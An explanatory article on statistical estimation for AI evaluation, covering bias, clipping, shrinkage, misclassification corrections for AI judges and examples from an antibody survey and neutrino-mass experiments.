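# Unbiased versus plausible estimates of AI performance from indirect signals

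## Why an estimate can be right on average and still impossible

Developers and regulators judge AI systems largely by estimated rates, such as how often a model complies with harmful requests or how often an agent finishes its task. Evaluators can rarely observe these rates directly at scale, so they use indirect signals, such as a second language model's grades of the outputs or a classifier's reading of the model's internal activations. A formula then converts the signal into an estimate. Some formulas are right on average but occasionally give an impossible number, such as a failure rate of −2%. Others give only possible numbers but have a systematic error. One can prove in a few lines that, in many settings, no formula avoids both faults.

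### Estimands, estimators and their errors

An evaluator wants to know how often a model fails on a stated set of inputs, such as a large collection of requests for help with fraud, where complying is a failure. The true share of failures, θ, is the estimand. An estimator is a rule that turns data into a number, and an estimate is the number it gives for a particular data set. If people label a random sample of outputs without mistakes, the obvious estimator is the share of failures in the sample.

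Naming the estimand takes care. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions, which can differ. *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) raises a related problem with attack success rates, which measure how often adversarial prompts get a model to misbehave. A prompt that works on 2% of tries will work at least once in 50 tries about 64% of the time, so a one-try rate and a best-of-50 rate are different estimands and shouldn't be compared as if they measured the same kind of safety.

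If the whole evaluation were repeated many times with a fresh sample each time, the estimates would vary. Their average minus θ is the estimator's bias, and an estimator is unbiased if its bias is zero for every possible value of θ. The variance measures how widely the estimates spread around their own average, and its square root is the standard deviation. With 200 perfectly labelled outputs and a true failure rate of 2%, the share of failures in the sample is an unbiased estimate with a standard deviation of about one percentage point.

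Mean squared error (MSE) combines the two kinds of error. It is the average squared distance between the estimate T and the truth:

MSE = average of (T − θ)² = bias² + variance

To derive this, let m be the average of T and split the error, T − θ, into (T − m) and (m − θ). Squaring their sum gives the square of each part plus a cross term, 2(m − θ)(T − m). The cross term averages to zero because T − m does, so the average squared error is the variance plus the squared bias.

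Under the formula, an estimator with a little bias can have a smaller MSE than an unbiased one if its variance is sufficiently lower. For example, introductory statistics courses often teach students to estimate the variance of a normal distribution by dividing the sum of squared deviations by n − 1, because dividing by n gives a biased estimate. Yet dividing by n gives a smaller MSE, as Hardy points out in *An Illuminating Counterexample*, though the difference is too small to matter.

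Evaluators often report an interval as well as a single number. An interval method's coverage is how often its intervals contain the true value over repeated samples, so a method with 95% coverage misses it one time in twenty. Coverage is a property of the method and guarantees nothing about any particular interval. A method with exactly 95% coverage can sometimes produce an interval entirely below zero for a quantity that can't be negative.

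Bayesian methods start with a prior, a probability distribution for the unknown quantity before the data come in. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the data to give a new distribution, the posterior. If the prior gives no probability to impossible failure rates, such as negative ones, neither does the posterior, so the posterior average is always a possible value. Whether that average is also plausible, meaning consistent with what evaluators already know, depends on the prior.

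### Undoing a distortion amplifies noise

A signal is indirect when it is related to the estimand but does not measure it. An AI judge, a language model that marks another model's outputs, is the standard example. Its sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags, and its specificity is the share of acceptable outputs that it passes. Neither is usually 100%, so the rate of flags, q, mixes real failures with false alarms:

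q = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Truong and Koyejo give an example with two models that both have a true attack success rate of 15%. The judge flags 85% of successful attacks on each, but it also flags 5% of the first model's harmless outputs and 15% of the second's. The observed rates are 17% and 25.5%, so the second model looks much less safe only because the judge flags more of its harmless outputs.

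An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can undo the distortion. Write J for sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, a quantity known as Youden's J, which is 0 for a useless test and 1 for a perfect one. Then q = (1 − specificity) + J × θ, and solving for θ gives

θ = (q − (1 − specificity)) / J

which is the Rogan–Gladen correction. If the error rates are exactly right, this estimator is unbiased. But the observed q comes from a finite sample and wobbles, and dividing by J enlarges the wobble. At J = 0.5 the standard deviation doubles and the variance quadruples. The same thing happens with any signal that responds only weakly to the quantity of interest, since a formula that magnifies a faint response has to magnify the noise along with it.

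Suppose the true failure rate is 1%, and the judge has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95%, so that J = 0.8. Out of 500 outputs, the judge flags 29 on average, about 25 of them false alarms. The corrected estimate has a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points, roughly three times what perfect labels on the same outputs would give. If the judge flags only 20, the formula returns −1.25%. The estimate is negative in roughly one evaluation out of five, even though the estimator is right on average and has been applied correctly.

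### Why no estimator can have both properties

The negative values look like a defect that a better formula might remove. It cannot, at least not without introducing bias.

When the judge is noisy, an unbiased estimator of the failure rate must return a negative number for some data sets. Suppose it never did. If the true failure rate were 0, its estimates would have to average exactly 0, and with no negative estimates to offset positive ones, every estimate would have to be 0. But false alarms alone could produce any number of flags out of 500, however improbable most of those numbers may be, so every possible data set can arise when the true rate is 0. The estimator would therefore return 0 whatever the data. Its estimates would then also average 0 when the true rate is 10%, so it would be biased.

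Somekh-Baruch, Leshem and Saligrama (2016) prove a general version of this in *On the Non-Existence of Unbiased Estimators in Constrained Estimation Problems*. Their theorem covers any set of allowed values with an extreme point, which is a point that does not lie between two others in the set. In the range from 0 to 1, the extreme points are 0 and 1. The theorem also requires the noise condition used above, that the same data be possible at the extreme point as elsewhere in the set. They say almost every constrained problem one can think of meets these conditions.

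They also identify an exception, which explains why ordinary counting works. When people label outputs without error and the true failure rate is 0, the sample never contains a failure. The data have no noise at that boundary, so the proof does not apply, and the sample share is both unbiased and always between 0 and 1. False alarms remove this exception because they add noise even when the true rate is 0. Somekh-Baruch and colleagues give a parallel case with the variance of a normal distribution centred on zero. An unbiased estimator of the variance can always stay at or above 0, since a variance of 0 means no noise. If the variance is instead known to be at least some higher value, no unbiased estimator can always stay at or above that value.

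Estimates can be unbiased again if they are allowed to fall outside the set of possible values. *Cramer-Rao Bound for Arbitrarily Constrained Sets* (2026) gives an example in which the quantity to estimate is an arrow of length 1 with unknown direction, and the data are a noisy copy of it. One estimator keeps the noisy copy's direction and sets its length to 1. These estimates point in different directions, so their average is too short. Lengthening each one by the right constant corrects the average, but every estimate is then longer than 1 and therefore impossible.

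Collecting more data does not solve the problem in general either. *On nonnegative unbiased estimators* (Jacob and Thiery, 2013) considers an algorithm that draws as many unbiased estimates of a number as it likes, then stops and returns an estimate of some function of that number. The paper proves that, unless the function is constant, no such algorithm can return estimates that are both unbiased and never negative for all possible distributions of the draws. To see why, suppose a tiny fraction of the draws are replaced with an enormous value, chosen so that the mean shifts and the function's true value falls. The algorithm almost never meets a replaced draw before it stops, so it returns nearly the same results as before. Its average could fall to the new true value only if it returned hugely negative estimates on the rare occasions when it did meet one. Extra knowledge about the draws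 sometimes makes a never-negative, unbiased estimate possible, but that knowledge has to come from outside the data.

### The only unbiased estimator, and an absurd one

Requiring an estimate to be unbiased can cause worse problems than an occasional negative rate. Suppose a deployed system's failures follow a Poisson distribution with an average of λ a week, so the probability of x failures in a week is λ^x exp(−λ)/x!. An evaluator has one week's count, X, and wants to estimate the probability that two weeks pass without any failure, which is exp(−2λ).

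Let δ(x) be the estimate for a count of x. Unbiasedness requires that the sum of δ(x) λ^x exp(−λ)/x! over all x equal exp(−2λ) for every λ. Multiplying both sides by exp(λ) shows that the sum of δ(x) λ^x/x! must equal exp(−λ), whose power series is the sum of (−1)^x λ^x/x!. Two power series that agree for every λ have the same coefficients, so the only unbiased estimate is δ(x) = (−1)^x.

The only unbiased estimate is therefore 1 after an even count and −1 after an odd one. As Hardy shows, the evaluator must report a probability of −1 when X = 3 and a probability of 1 when X = 200, which means being certain of two failure-free weeks after a week with 200 failures. The maximum likelihood estimate, exp(−2X), is biased but far better. At λ = 1, where the true probability is about 0.14, its bias is 0.29, but its MSE is 0.28, compared with 0.98 for the unbiased estimate.

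The problem is worse when estimating the probability of three clean weeks in a row. *Maximum likelihood estimators uniformly minimize distribution variance among distribution unbiased estimators* (2015) recounts an example from the statistician Erich Lehmann, in which the target is exp(−3λ) and the unique best unbiased estimator is (−2)^X, where X is the observed count. Counts of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 give estimates of 1, −2, 4, −8 and 16, but a probability must lie between 0 and 1.

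### What clipping gains and what it costs

The simplest repair is clipping, which replaces any estimate outside the possible range with the nearest possible value. For example, an estimated failure rate of −1.25% becomes 0%.

If the true value θ lies between 0 and 1, clipping an estimate to that range never increases its error. When the raw estimate T is below 0, clipping raises it to 0 and reduces the error from θ − T to θ. The same argument applies to estimates above 1, and estimates already in the range don't change. Since no individual error increases, the mean squared error (MSE) can't increase either.

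Even a possible estimate can be implausible. The MIT course notes *Estimation and convexity* (2003) discuss a variant of the Poisson example in which the count is recorded only when it is at least 1. The only unbiased estimator of exp(−λ) again alternates between 1 and −1. Replacing −1 with 0 lowers the expected error, but the resulting estimate still jumps between the highest and lowest possible values depending on whether the count is odd or even.

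In a geometric example from Hardy, a prior does better than clipping. A light source sits at an unknown point in a disk of radius 1. A dart lands at a random spot in the disk and casts a shadow at a point X on the rim, and an observer outside sees only the shadow. Shadows tend to fall away from the light, so a sensible guess is somewhat past the centre, on the side opposite X. The unbiased estimator is −2X, which is always one radius outside the disk, and its MSE is between 3 and 4, depending on where the light is. Clipping moves the estimate to −X, on the rim, and lowers the MSE to exactly 1. With a uniform prior over the disk, the posterior mean is −X/4, and its MSE is never above 0.82.

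Biased estimators have done better in every comparison so far, but their bias matters when estimates are averaged. Suppose 100 evaluations each estimate a failure rate whose true value is 0, with independent normal noise of standard deviation 0.02. About half of the raw estimates fall below zero. Clipping these to zero removes their errors and leaves the positive estimates unchanged, which cuts the MSE of a single estimate from 0.0004 to 0.0002. But the positive errors no longer have negative ones to offset them, so the average clipped estimate is expected to be 0.02/√(2π), or about 0.008.

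| Estimate of a true rate of 0 | Average value | MSE |
|---|---|---|
| One raw estimate | 0 | 0.0004 |
| One clipped estimate | 0.008 | 0.0002 |
| Mean of 100 raw estimates | 0 | 0.000004 |
| Mean of 100 clipped estimates | 0.008 | 0.000065 |
| Mean of 100 raw estimates, clipped once at the end | 0.0008 | 0.000002 |

Averaging 100 independent estimates divides the variance by 100 but doesn't change the bias. When the true failure rate is zero, clipping each estimate before averaging gives an average of 0.8% and about 16 times the MSE of the unclipped average. Clipping already gives a higher MSE with five evaluations. The bias is largest at a true rate of zero and shrinks quickly as the rate rises. At a true rate of 0.04, two standard deviations above zero, it is under 0.0002.

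The last row of the table shows that averaging the estimates first and clipping the average once gives the lowest error. This requires the raw values, including negative ones, so a laboratory that publishes only clipped figures prevents others from pooling its results this way.

### Shrinkage and the James–Stein estimator

Clipping uses only the range of possible values, whereas shrinkage uses more information by pulling a noisy estimate towards a steadier value, such as a group average.

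Take N unknown quantities, each with one measurement z, and choose units so that the normal noise in each measurement has a standard deviation of 1. If the quantities themselves follow a normal prior with mean 0 and variance A, the posterior mean of each is its measurement times 1 − 1/(A + 1). With A = 1 this pulls every measurement halfway to zero and halves the expected total squared error. The trouble is that evaluators rarely know A. The measurements carry information about it, though. If S is the sum of their squares, then (N − 2)/S is an unbiased estimator of 1/(A + 1). Substituting it gives the James–Stein estimator, the founding example of what statisticians now call empirical Bayes methods:

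estimate = (1 − (N − 2)/S) × z

When the prior is right, not knowing A adds only modest error. *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* gives a figure of 20% more error than the ideal rule for ten quantities with A = 1. In 1961, Willard James and Charles Stein startled statisticians by proving a theorem that uses no prior. With three or more quantities, the estimator has a smaller expected total squared error than the raw measurements for every possible set of true values. This holds even when the quantities are unrelated, and Scientific American's *Stein's Paradox in Statistics* (1977) presented the result to general readers as a paradox.

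The proof uses an identity for normal noise. For any smooth rule, the expected total squared error is the average of three terms added together: the squared distance between estimates and measurements, minus N, plus twice the sum of the slopes, where a slope is how fast an estimate changes with its own measurement. For the James–Stein rule, the squared distance is (N − 2)²/S and the slopes sum to N − (N − 2)²/S. Its expected total squared error is therefore N minus the average of (N − 2)²/S. The raw measurements have an expected total squared error of N, so the James–Stein rule always has a lower expected error when N is at least 3.

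The formula contains another unbiased estimator that can return impossible values, (N − 2)/S. The quantity it estimates, 1/(A + 1), never exceeds 1, but (N − 2)/S does whenever the measurements happen to lie close to zero. The formula then gives every estimate the opposite sign from its measurement. In *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, Efron and Morris (1975) cap (N − 2)/S at 1, which further lowers the expected total error for every set of true values.

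Efron and Morris tested a version that shrinks towards the group mean on 18 baseball players, predicting each one's batting average for the rest of the 1970 season from his first 45 times at bat. On a scale where the noise is about equal for every player, the total squared error fell from 17.56 to 5.01, and 15 of the 18 predictions improved. The prediction for Roberto Clemente, whom they had included because he was known to be exceptionally good, did not improve. He had hit .400 so far, the formula lowered his estimate to .290, and he hit .346 for the rest of the season.

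Clemente's case shows a limit of the theorem, which applies to the total error and guarantees nothing about any one component. *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* reports a simulation with ten true values, nine between about −0.8 and 1.9 and one at 4. Shrinkage reduced the total error from 10.12 to 8.13 and helped all nine ordinary cases, but it nearly doubled the error for the outlier, from 1.08 to 2.04. Efron and Morris note that the risk for one component can be as much as N/4 times that of its raw measurement. A low total error would therefore be of little help to an evaluator deciding whether to release one unusually failure-prone model.

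Their compromise shrinks estimates as before but caps how far any estimate can move from its measurement. For the baseball data, one such cap reduces the worst possible risk for a single player from 4.60 to 1.52, where 1 is the risk of the raw average, and keeps 80% of the overall reduction in risk. But the cap made that season's worst prediction worse. Thurman Munson started at .178 and finished at .316, and the cap left his estimate further from the truth than full shrinkage did.

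## Two measurements that came out near or below zero

Epidemiologists and particle physicists often estimate quantities close to zero from noisy indirect signals. Their standard formulas sometimes give negative numbers, and the two fields have handled this differently.

### The Santa Clara antibody survey

On 3 and 4 April 2020, a Stanford-led team tested 3,330 residents of Santa Clara County, California, for antibodies to the virus that causes COVID-19. Antibodies remain after an infection, so the survey could count people who had never been diagnosed. Fifty tests, or 1.5%, came back positive. After several adjustments, *COVID-19 Antibody Seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California* (Bendavid, Mulaney and colleagues, 2020) estimated that 2.49% to 4.16% of the county had been infected, or 50 to 85 times the number of confirmed cases. This implied that the virus killed between 0.12% and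 0.2% of the people it infected. Estimates from areas with outbreaks had ranged from 0.5% to 1%, according to *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity* (Gelman and Carpenter, 2020).

The estimand, θ, is the share of residents who had been infected. The share of positive tests, p, includes false positives, just as an AI judge's flags include false alarms, so the Rogan–Gladen correction applies here too. The correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests, subtracts the false positive rate from p and divides the result by Youden's J.

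To measure the test's error rates, the manufacturer and the Stanford team had tried it on blood samples whose status they knew. It detected 103 of 122 positive samples and correctly gave a negative result for 399 of 401 negative ones, so the estimated sensitivity is 84.4% and the estimated specificity 99.5%. With these values, the corrected estimate is 1.2%, and about a third of the 50 positives would be false.

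Bendavid and colleagues got higher figures mainly because they first reweighted the sample to match the county by sex, ethnic group and zip code, which raised the positive rate from 1.5% to 2.81%. But the dispute over the survey was largely about specificity. In the next table, sensitivity stays at 84.4% and only specificity changes.

| Assumed specificity | False positives expected if none of the 3,330 were infected | Corrected estimate |
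|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1.8% |
| 99.5% | 17 | 1.2% |
| 99% | 33 | 0.6% |
| 98.5% | 50 | 0.0% |
| 98% | 67 | −0.6% |

If the test's specificity were 98.5%, false alarms would account for all 50 positives. The test would have shown that specificity if it had wrongly flagged six of the 401 negative samples instead of two. A test with a true specificity of 98.5% would flag two or fewer by chance about 6% of the time. The survey's 95% interval for specificity ran from 98.3% to 99.9%, so it included values at which the corrected estimate, before reweighting, is negative.

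Near these values, an error of one percentage point in specificity changes the estimate by about 1.2 points, while the same error in sensitivity changes it by less than 0.02 points. This is because specificity applies to the roughly 99% of people who were never infected, and sensitivity only to the remaining 1%.

Bendavid and colleagues warned that a specificity below 97.9% would cut their reweighted estimate from 2.8% to less than 1% and bring zero inside its uncertainty range. They later revised the preprint. *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus* gives the new estimates as 1.2% without reweighting (95% interval 0.7% to 1.8%) and 2.8% with reweighting (1.3% to 4.7%).

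### A Bayesian reanalysis

The statistician Andrew Gelman thought even the revised interval was too narrow. In a blog post, *Simple Bayesian analysis inference of coronavirus infection rate from the Stanford study* (2020), he estimated that the unweighted rate was between 0.3% and 2.4%. Most of the extra width came from the possibility that the test's accuracy varied between laboratories.

In their paper two months later, Gelman and Carpenter treated the infection rate, the sensitivity and the specificity as unknowns, each with a uniform prior between 0 and 1. Every combination of the three predicts a number of positives in the survey and in the tests on known samples. Bayes' rule gives more weight to combinations that predict the actual counts well, so the result automatically includes the uncertainty about the error rates.

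This first model gave a 95% interval of 0 to 1.8%. Gelman and Carpenter used the shortest interval that contains 95% of the posterior. The more common central interval leaves out 2.5% of the posterior at each end, so for a quantity that can't be negative it always starts above zero, even when zero fits the data well.

The revised preprint used more evidence about the test, from 13 studies of specificity and three of sensitivity. The studies' results differed by more than chance would explain, so Gelman and Carpenter gave each laboratory its own error rates, which varied around a common average. This model also requires a prior for how much the rates vary. They first used a weak prior, under which it would be unremarkable for one laboratory to detect 60% of infections and another 92%. With this prior, the interval for the infection rate became 0 to 16%.

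An infection rate of 16% seems absurd when only 1.5% of tests were positive, because the test would have had to miss nearly all infections. Under the weak prior, three sensitivity studies were too few to rule that out, and the 95% interval for sensitivity extended down to 6.5%. Nobody believed the test was that bad, so 16% was possible but not plausible. Restricting the estimate to the range from 0 to 1 did not exclude it.

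Gelman and Carpenter then chose a stronger prior, under which most laboratories would detect about 78% to 87% of infections. The interval narrowed to 0.1–2.1%. The posterior median was 1.6% under both priors, but the upper limit was almost eight times as high under the weaker one.

Gelman and Carpenter's analysis depends heavily on the prior, but they argue that any method has this dependence and that the Bayesian one makes it visible. Bendavid and colleagues, for example, had pooled the validation studies as if every laboratory had the same error rates, which amounts to a prior that allows no variation between laboratories. The statistician Will Fithian used non-Bayesian methods and similarly concluded that the survey's positive rate is compatible with no infections once specificity is allowed to vary.

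This reply is convincing about the survey, but it leaves a practical problem. Gelman and Carpenter tightened their prior after the weak one gave an unbelievable answer. They had a good reason, since few experts would expect a test's sensitivity to vary so much, but an analyst with a stake in the result could do the same for a worse reason. They partly guard against this by showing how the interval changes across a range of priors.

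They concluded that the data were consistent with both a near-zero infection rate and the original claim that infections were 50 to 85 times the confirmed cases. They did not think the true rate was zero, but other evidence from the time suggested that it was low. *SARS-CoV-2 seroprevalence and neutralizing activity in donor and patient blood* found antibodies in one of 387 hospital patients (0.26%) and one of 1,000 blood donors (0.1%) in the San Francisco Bay Area in early April, though neither group was a random sample of the county's residents.

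### When the correction increases the error

Even when a corrected estimate is positive, it can be further from the truth than the raw one. The Rogan-Gladen correction can have a larger mean squared error than the uncorrected share of positives, and *A decision criterion for the application of the Rogan-Gladen estimator in prevalence studies* (Greiner, 2003) addresses when to use it.

The trade-off is easiest to see when the error rates are known exactly. The raw share has a bias of p − θ and some variance V. The correction removes the bias but divides the variance by J², so it lowers the MSE only if

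(p − θ)² > V × (1/J² − 1)

A larger survey reduces V but not the raw share's bias, so if the raw share is biased, the corrected estimate will be more accurate in a large enough sample. In a small sample with a weak test, it can easily be less accurate.

Estimating the error rates adds more variance. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies the correction to 225 pregnant people in East Africa who took a rapid HIV test. Twelve (5.3%) tested positive. In a separate validation study, the test had detected 208 of 221 infections and given a negative result for 31 of 32 uninfected people. The corrected estimate of HIV prevalence is 2.4%, with a standard error (its estimated standard deviation) of 3.7 percentage points.

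Suppose the true rate is 2.4% and the estimated error rates are correct. The raw share then has a bias of 2.9 points and a standard deviation of 1.5 points, so its root mean squared error is about 3.3 points, compared with 3.7 for the corrected estimate. The raw share does better by this measure even though it averages more than double the true rate. About 80% of the corrected estimate's variance comes from measuring specificity on only 32 people. With 320 people, its standard error would fall to about 2 points, and it would do clearly better than the raw share.

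The same trade-off occurs when researchers study what causes an outcome. *Does It Always Help to Adjust for Misclassification of a Binary Outcome* (2005) shows, in simulations based on agricultural injury data, that adjusting for misclassified outcomes can increase the MSE of an estimated association.

A Bayesian estimate is one alternative to choosing between the raw and corrected figures. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* (Flor, Weiß and colleagues, 2020) tested it against the Rogan–Gladen correction on almost a million simulated data sets. The correction gave values below 0 or above 1 in 4% of them. The Bayesian estimates were slightly more accurate overall, and their advantage was clearest where the correction gave an impossible value.

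The comparison somewhat favoured the Bayesian method because the simulation drew true rates uniformly between 0 and 1, matching the method's uniform prior. In real surveys of rare infections, true rates are bunched near zero, where a uniform prior tends to pull estimates upwards. The more worrying result for ordinary practice is that 95% intervals from four traditional methods contained the true rate much less than 95% of the time. Three of these methods treat the estimated sensitivity and specificity as exact, which makes their intervals too narrow.

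### Negative values for the squared mass of the neutrino

Particle physicists have a similar problem with the neutrino, a very light particle that is hard to detect. They can estimate its mass from the decay of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. Each decay releases an electron and an antineutrino, which share a fixed amount of energy. If the antineutrino has mass, it takes at least the energy equivalent of that mass, so slightly fewer electrons have energies near the maximum.

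Let ε be the gap between an electron's energy and the maximum it could have if the antineutrino had no mass. Near the maximum, the number of electrons at each energy is proportional to ε√(ε² − m²), where m is the mass. When ε is much larger than m, this is approximately

ε² − m²/2

The mass therefore shows up as a small deficit proportional to its square, and physicists fit m² to the data. If chance produces a few more electrons near the maximum than a massless particle would, the best fit has a negative m². No real particle has a negative squared mass, but when the true value is tiny compared with the noise, about half of all well-run experiments should report a negative value.

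Physicists publish the negative values because others will combine them with further measurements. KATRIN, a tritium experiment in Karlsruhe, Germany, reported −1.0 eV² in 2019, with an uncertainty of about 1. (An electronvolt, or eV, is a unit of energy that physicists also use for mass.) Its second dataset gave 0.26 eV², with an uncertainty of 0.34. Averaging the two, with more weight on the more precise result, gives about 0.13 eV². If KATRIN had replaced the first result with zero, the average would have risen to 0.23 eV², for the same reason that averages of clipped failure rates come out too high.

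A negative value can also reveal a mistake that a published value of zero would hide. In 1995, a group at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California reported about −130 eV², more than five standard deviations below zero and too far for chance to be a plausible explanation. Physicists later traced the discrepancy largely to errors in the calculated energies of the molecules that the decay leaves behind.

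Epidemiologists can interpret negative infection rates in the same way. Flor and colleagues suggest that when a correction produces an impossible estimate, the assumed error rates may not apply to the people surveyed, and that it may be better not to correct until someone has checked those rates. A slightly negative value, however, may be only sampling noise.

### The Feldman–Cousins interval

Physicists report an upper limit on how heavy the neutrino could be, because a negative best fit doesn't provide one. The usual formulas for this limit become unreliable when the result is low.

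If a quantity μ can't be negative but its measurement x has normal noise, the ordinary 90% interval can contain no possible value of μ. In units where the noise has a standard deviation of 1, that interval is x ± 1.64, so a measurement of −2 gives an interval from −3.64 to −0.36. A slightly less extreme result can be more misleading. The usual one-sided 90% upper limit is x + 1.28, so a measurement of −1.2 gives a limit of 0.08. A reader could conclude that the experiment was extremely precise, when the limit is low only because noise happened to push the measurement down.

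These intervals do have 90% coverage, but some of their misses are obvious from the interval itself.

Physicists also used to choose the type of interval after seeing the data. They might report an upper limit if x was below 3 and a two-sided interval if x was above 3. This is called flip-flopping, and it reduces coverage. If μ is 2, the upper limit misses μ when x is below 0.72, which happens 10% of the time. The two-sided interval misses μ when x is above 3.64, which happens another 5% of the time, so the supposed 90% interval has 85% coverage.

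*A Unified Approach to the Classical Statistical Analysis of Small Signals*, which Gary Feldman and Robert Cousins published in 1998, solves both problems with one procedure. It reverses the usual order by starting from the possible values of μ:

1. For each possible μ, list every measurement x that could occur and give it a score, R. The score is the probability density of x under μ, divided by its density under whichever possible value fits x best. The best-fitting value is x itself if x is positive, and 0 otherwise.
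2. Accept measurements in order of score, highest first, until the accepted ones have a total probability of 90% under μ.
3. Do this for every μ. When the real measurement arrives, report all the values of μ that accept it.

Whatever the true μ is, the measurement has a 90% chance of falling in the set accepted for that μ, so the interval has 90% coverage. Any other rule for choosing sets with 90% probability would give the same coverage. The score also prevents empty intervals. Every measurement gets the top score of 1 under its own best-fitting μ, so it is always accepted for that value, and the interval always includes that value.

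If μ = 0.81, for example, a measurement of −1 is 1.81 below μ and a measurement of 2.32 is only 1.51 above it, so −1 is less probable. But no possible value of μ makes −1 very probable, so the score compares its probability at μ = 0.81 with its probability at μ = 0 instead of μ = −1. The two measurements then have equal scores of about 0.32, and the range between them has a probability of 90%. For any larger μ, −1 falls outside the accepted range, so an experiment that measures −1 reports an interval from 0 to 0.81.

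| Measurement | Ordinary 90% interval | Feldman–Cousins 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | −3.64 to −0.36 | 0 to 0.40 |
| −1 | −2.64 to 0.64 | 0 to 0.81 |
| 0 | −1.64 to 1.64 | 0 to 1.64 |
| 1 | −0.64 to 2.64 | 0 to 2.64 |
| 2 | 0.36 to 3.64 | 0.58 to 3.64 |

The lower end of the interval rises above zero once the measurement passes 1.28. The physicist doesn't have to choose between reporting an upper limit and a two-sided interval, because the procedure moves smoothly from one to the other. *Detection of VHE Gamma Radiation from the Pulsar Wind Nebula MSH 15-52* (2009) calls this particularly important for small signals, where nobody knows in advance which kind of result to expect.

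The procedure does not fully cure misleadingly short intervals. In the table, a measurement of −2 still gives a limit four times tighter than a measurement of 0 from the same equipment. In experiments that count events, the effect can look perverse. *A Unified Approach to the Classical Statistical Analysis of Small Signals* tabulates 68% intervals for a signal on top of a known background. An experiment that expects six background events and sees none gets an interval of 0 to 0.18 events. One that expects 15 and sees none gets 0 to 0.15, so the experiment with more background reports the tighter limit. Feldman and Cousins recommend that experiments with fewer events than expected also publish their sensitivity, by which they mean the average limit that the same experiment would obtain if there were no signal. (This has nothing to do with a medical test's sensitivity.)

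### KATRIN's 2025 result

A recent KATRIN result shows how much the choice of interval can matter. *Direct neutrino-mass measurement based on 259 days of KATRIN data* (Aker, Batzler and colleagues, preprint 2024, published in *Science* in 2025) reports a best fit for m² of −0.14 eV², with an uncertainty of 0.13 upwards and 0.15 downwards. That is about one standard deviation below zero, which is unremarkable if the true value is very small. Other experiments have shown that neutrinos have some mass, so the true value is positive, but it could be far too small for KATRIN to distinguish from zero.

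If the noise is roughly normal with a standard deviation of 0.13 eV², the ordinary one-sided 90% limit on m² is about 0.03 eV². Taking the square root gives a mass limit of 0.16 eV. The Feldman–Cousins method gives about 0.3 eV, and KATRIN's headline limit is 0.45 eV.

The headline figure comes from a different construction, by the physicists Alexey Lokhov and Fyodor Tkachov. It gives every negative best fit the same limit as a best fit of exactly zero, so an experiment can't report a tighter limit just because its data fluctuated downwards. All three methods guarantee at least 90% coverage, so coverage gives no reason to prefer 0.45 eV to 0.16 eV. KATRIN reported the less impressive limit because it reflects what the equipment can measure.

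### What each field publishes

Flor and colleagues describe clipping estimates to the range from 0 to 1 as normal practice in epidemiology, so a negative estimate is usually reported as 0. An online calculator run by the epidemiology consultancy Ausvet instead prints "<0", which alerts the user to a problem but omits the value. Some researchers avoid negative estimates by not correcting the raw results. Flor and colleagues cite an Australian study of the stomach bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* that reported only the raw share of positive tests. Correcting that share would have given two age groups negative infection rates.

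These choices suit a health official who needs a usable figure for one place and does not plan to average it with others. They work badly for later analysts unless the researchers also publish their counts. Bendavid and colleagues published theirs, so Gelman and Carpenter could redo the main calculation from three fractions: 50 of 3,330, 399 of 401 and 103 of 122. They could not redo the reweighting that had almost doubled the estimate, because the data on individual participants were not available. They tested their own version on simulated data instead.

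KATRIN publishes both a best fit of −0.14 eV², with its uncertainty, and an upper limit of 0.45 eV. Physicists can use the best fit and uncertainty to combine experiments, and cosmologists can use the limit to see how heavy neutrinos might be.

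## Correcting an AI judge's scores with a small set of human labels

Unlike the epidemiologists, evaluators of AI models can usually pay people to label some of the outputs that the judge has scored, which lets them measure the judge's errors on the material it has to grade. The outputs that both people and the judge have scored form the calibration set, and those that only the judge has scored form the test set. Researchers have proposed two main ways to combine the sets. One is usually much more precise, but the other can still work when the sets differ in a particular way.

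### How raw scores mislead

Suppose the estimand θ is a model's accuracy, the share of its answers that people would call correct. A positive is now a correct answer instead of a failure, so the judge's sensitivity is the share of correct answers it accepts, and its specificity is the share of incorrect answers it rejects. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the example of a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. It accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones, so the share of answers it accepts is, on average,

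p = 0.9θ + 0.3(1 − θ) = 0.3 + 0.6θ

This equals θ only when θ is 0.75. The raw score is too high when θ is lower, because the judge wrongly accepts more answers than it wrongly rejects, and too low when θ is higher. A model with 20% accuracy scores 42%, and one with 95% accuracy scores 87%. For any judge, the raw score equals θ when θ is (1 − specificity)/(2 − sensitivity − specificity).

### The plug-in correction and its interval

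Lee and colleagues use the Rogan–Gladen correction. They estimate p from the test set and the judge's sensitivity and specificity from the calibration set, then plug all three into the formula. Some benchmarks already report scores this way, including *AuAu* (2026), which measures authoritarian leanings in language models and calls the method "adjusted count".

The estimate is uncertain for two reasons, because both sets are finite samples. Let n be the number of test items, and let m₁ and m₀ be the numbers of correct and incorrect answers in the calibration set. Write s₁ for sensitivity, s₀ for specificity and J for Youden's J. Then

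variance ≈ [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² s₀(1 − s₀)/m₀ + θ² s₁(1 − s₁)/m₁] / J²

The first term comes from the test set and the other two from the calibration set. With the example judge, a true accuracy of 50%, 1,000 test items and 100 calibration answers of each kind, the standard deviation is 5.2 percentage points. The calibration set accounts for three quarters of the variance, so even an unlimited test set would only reduce the standard deviation to 4.6 points.

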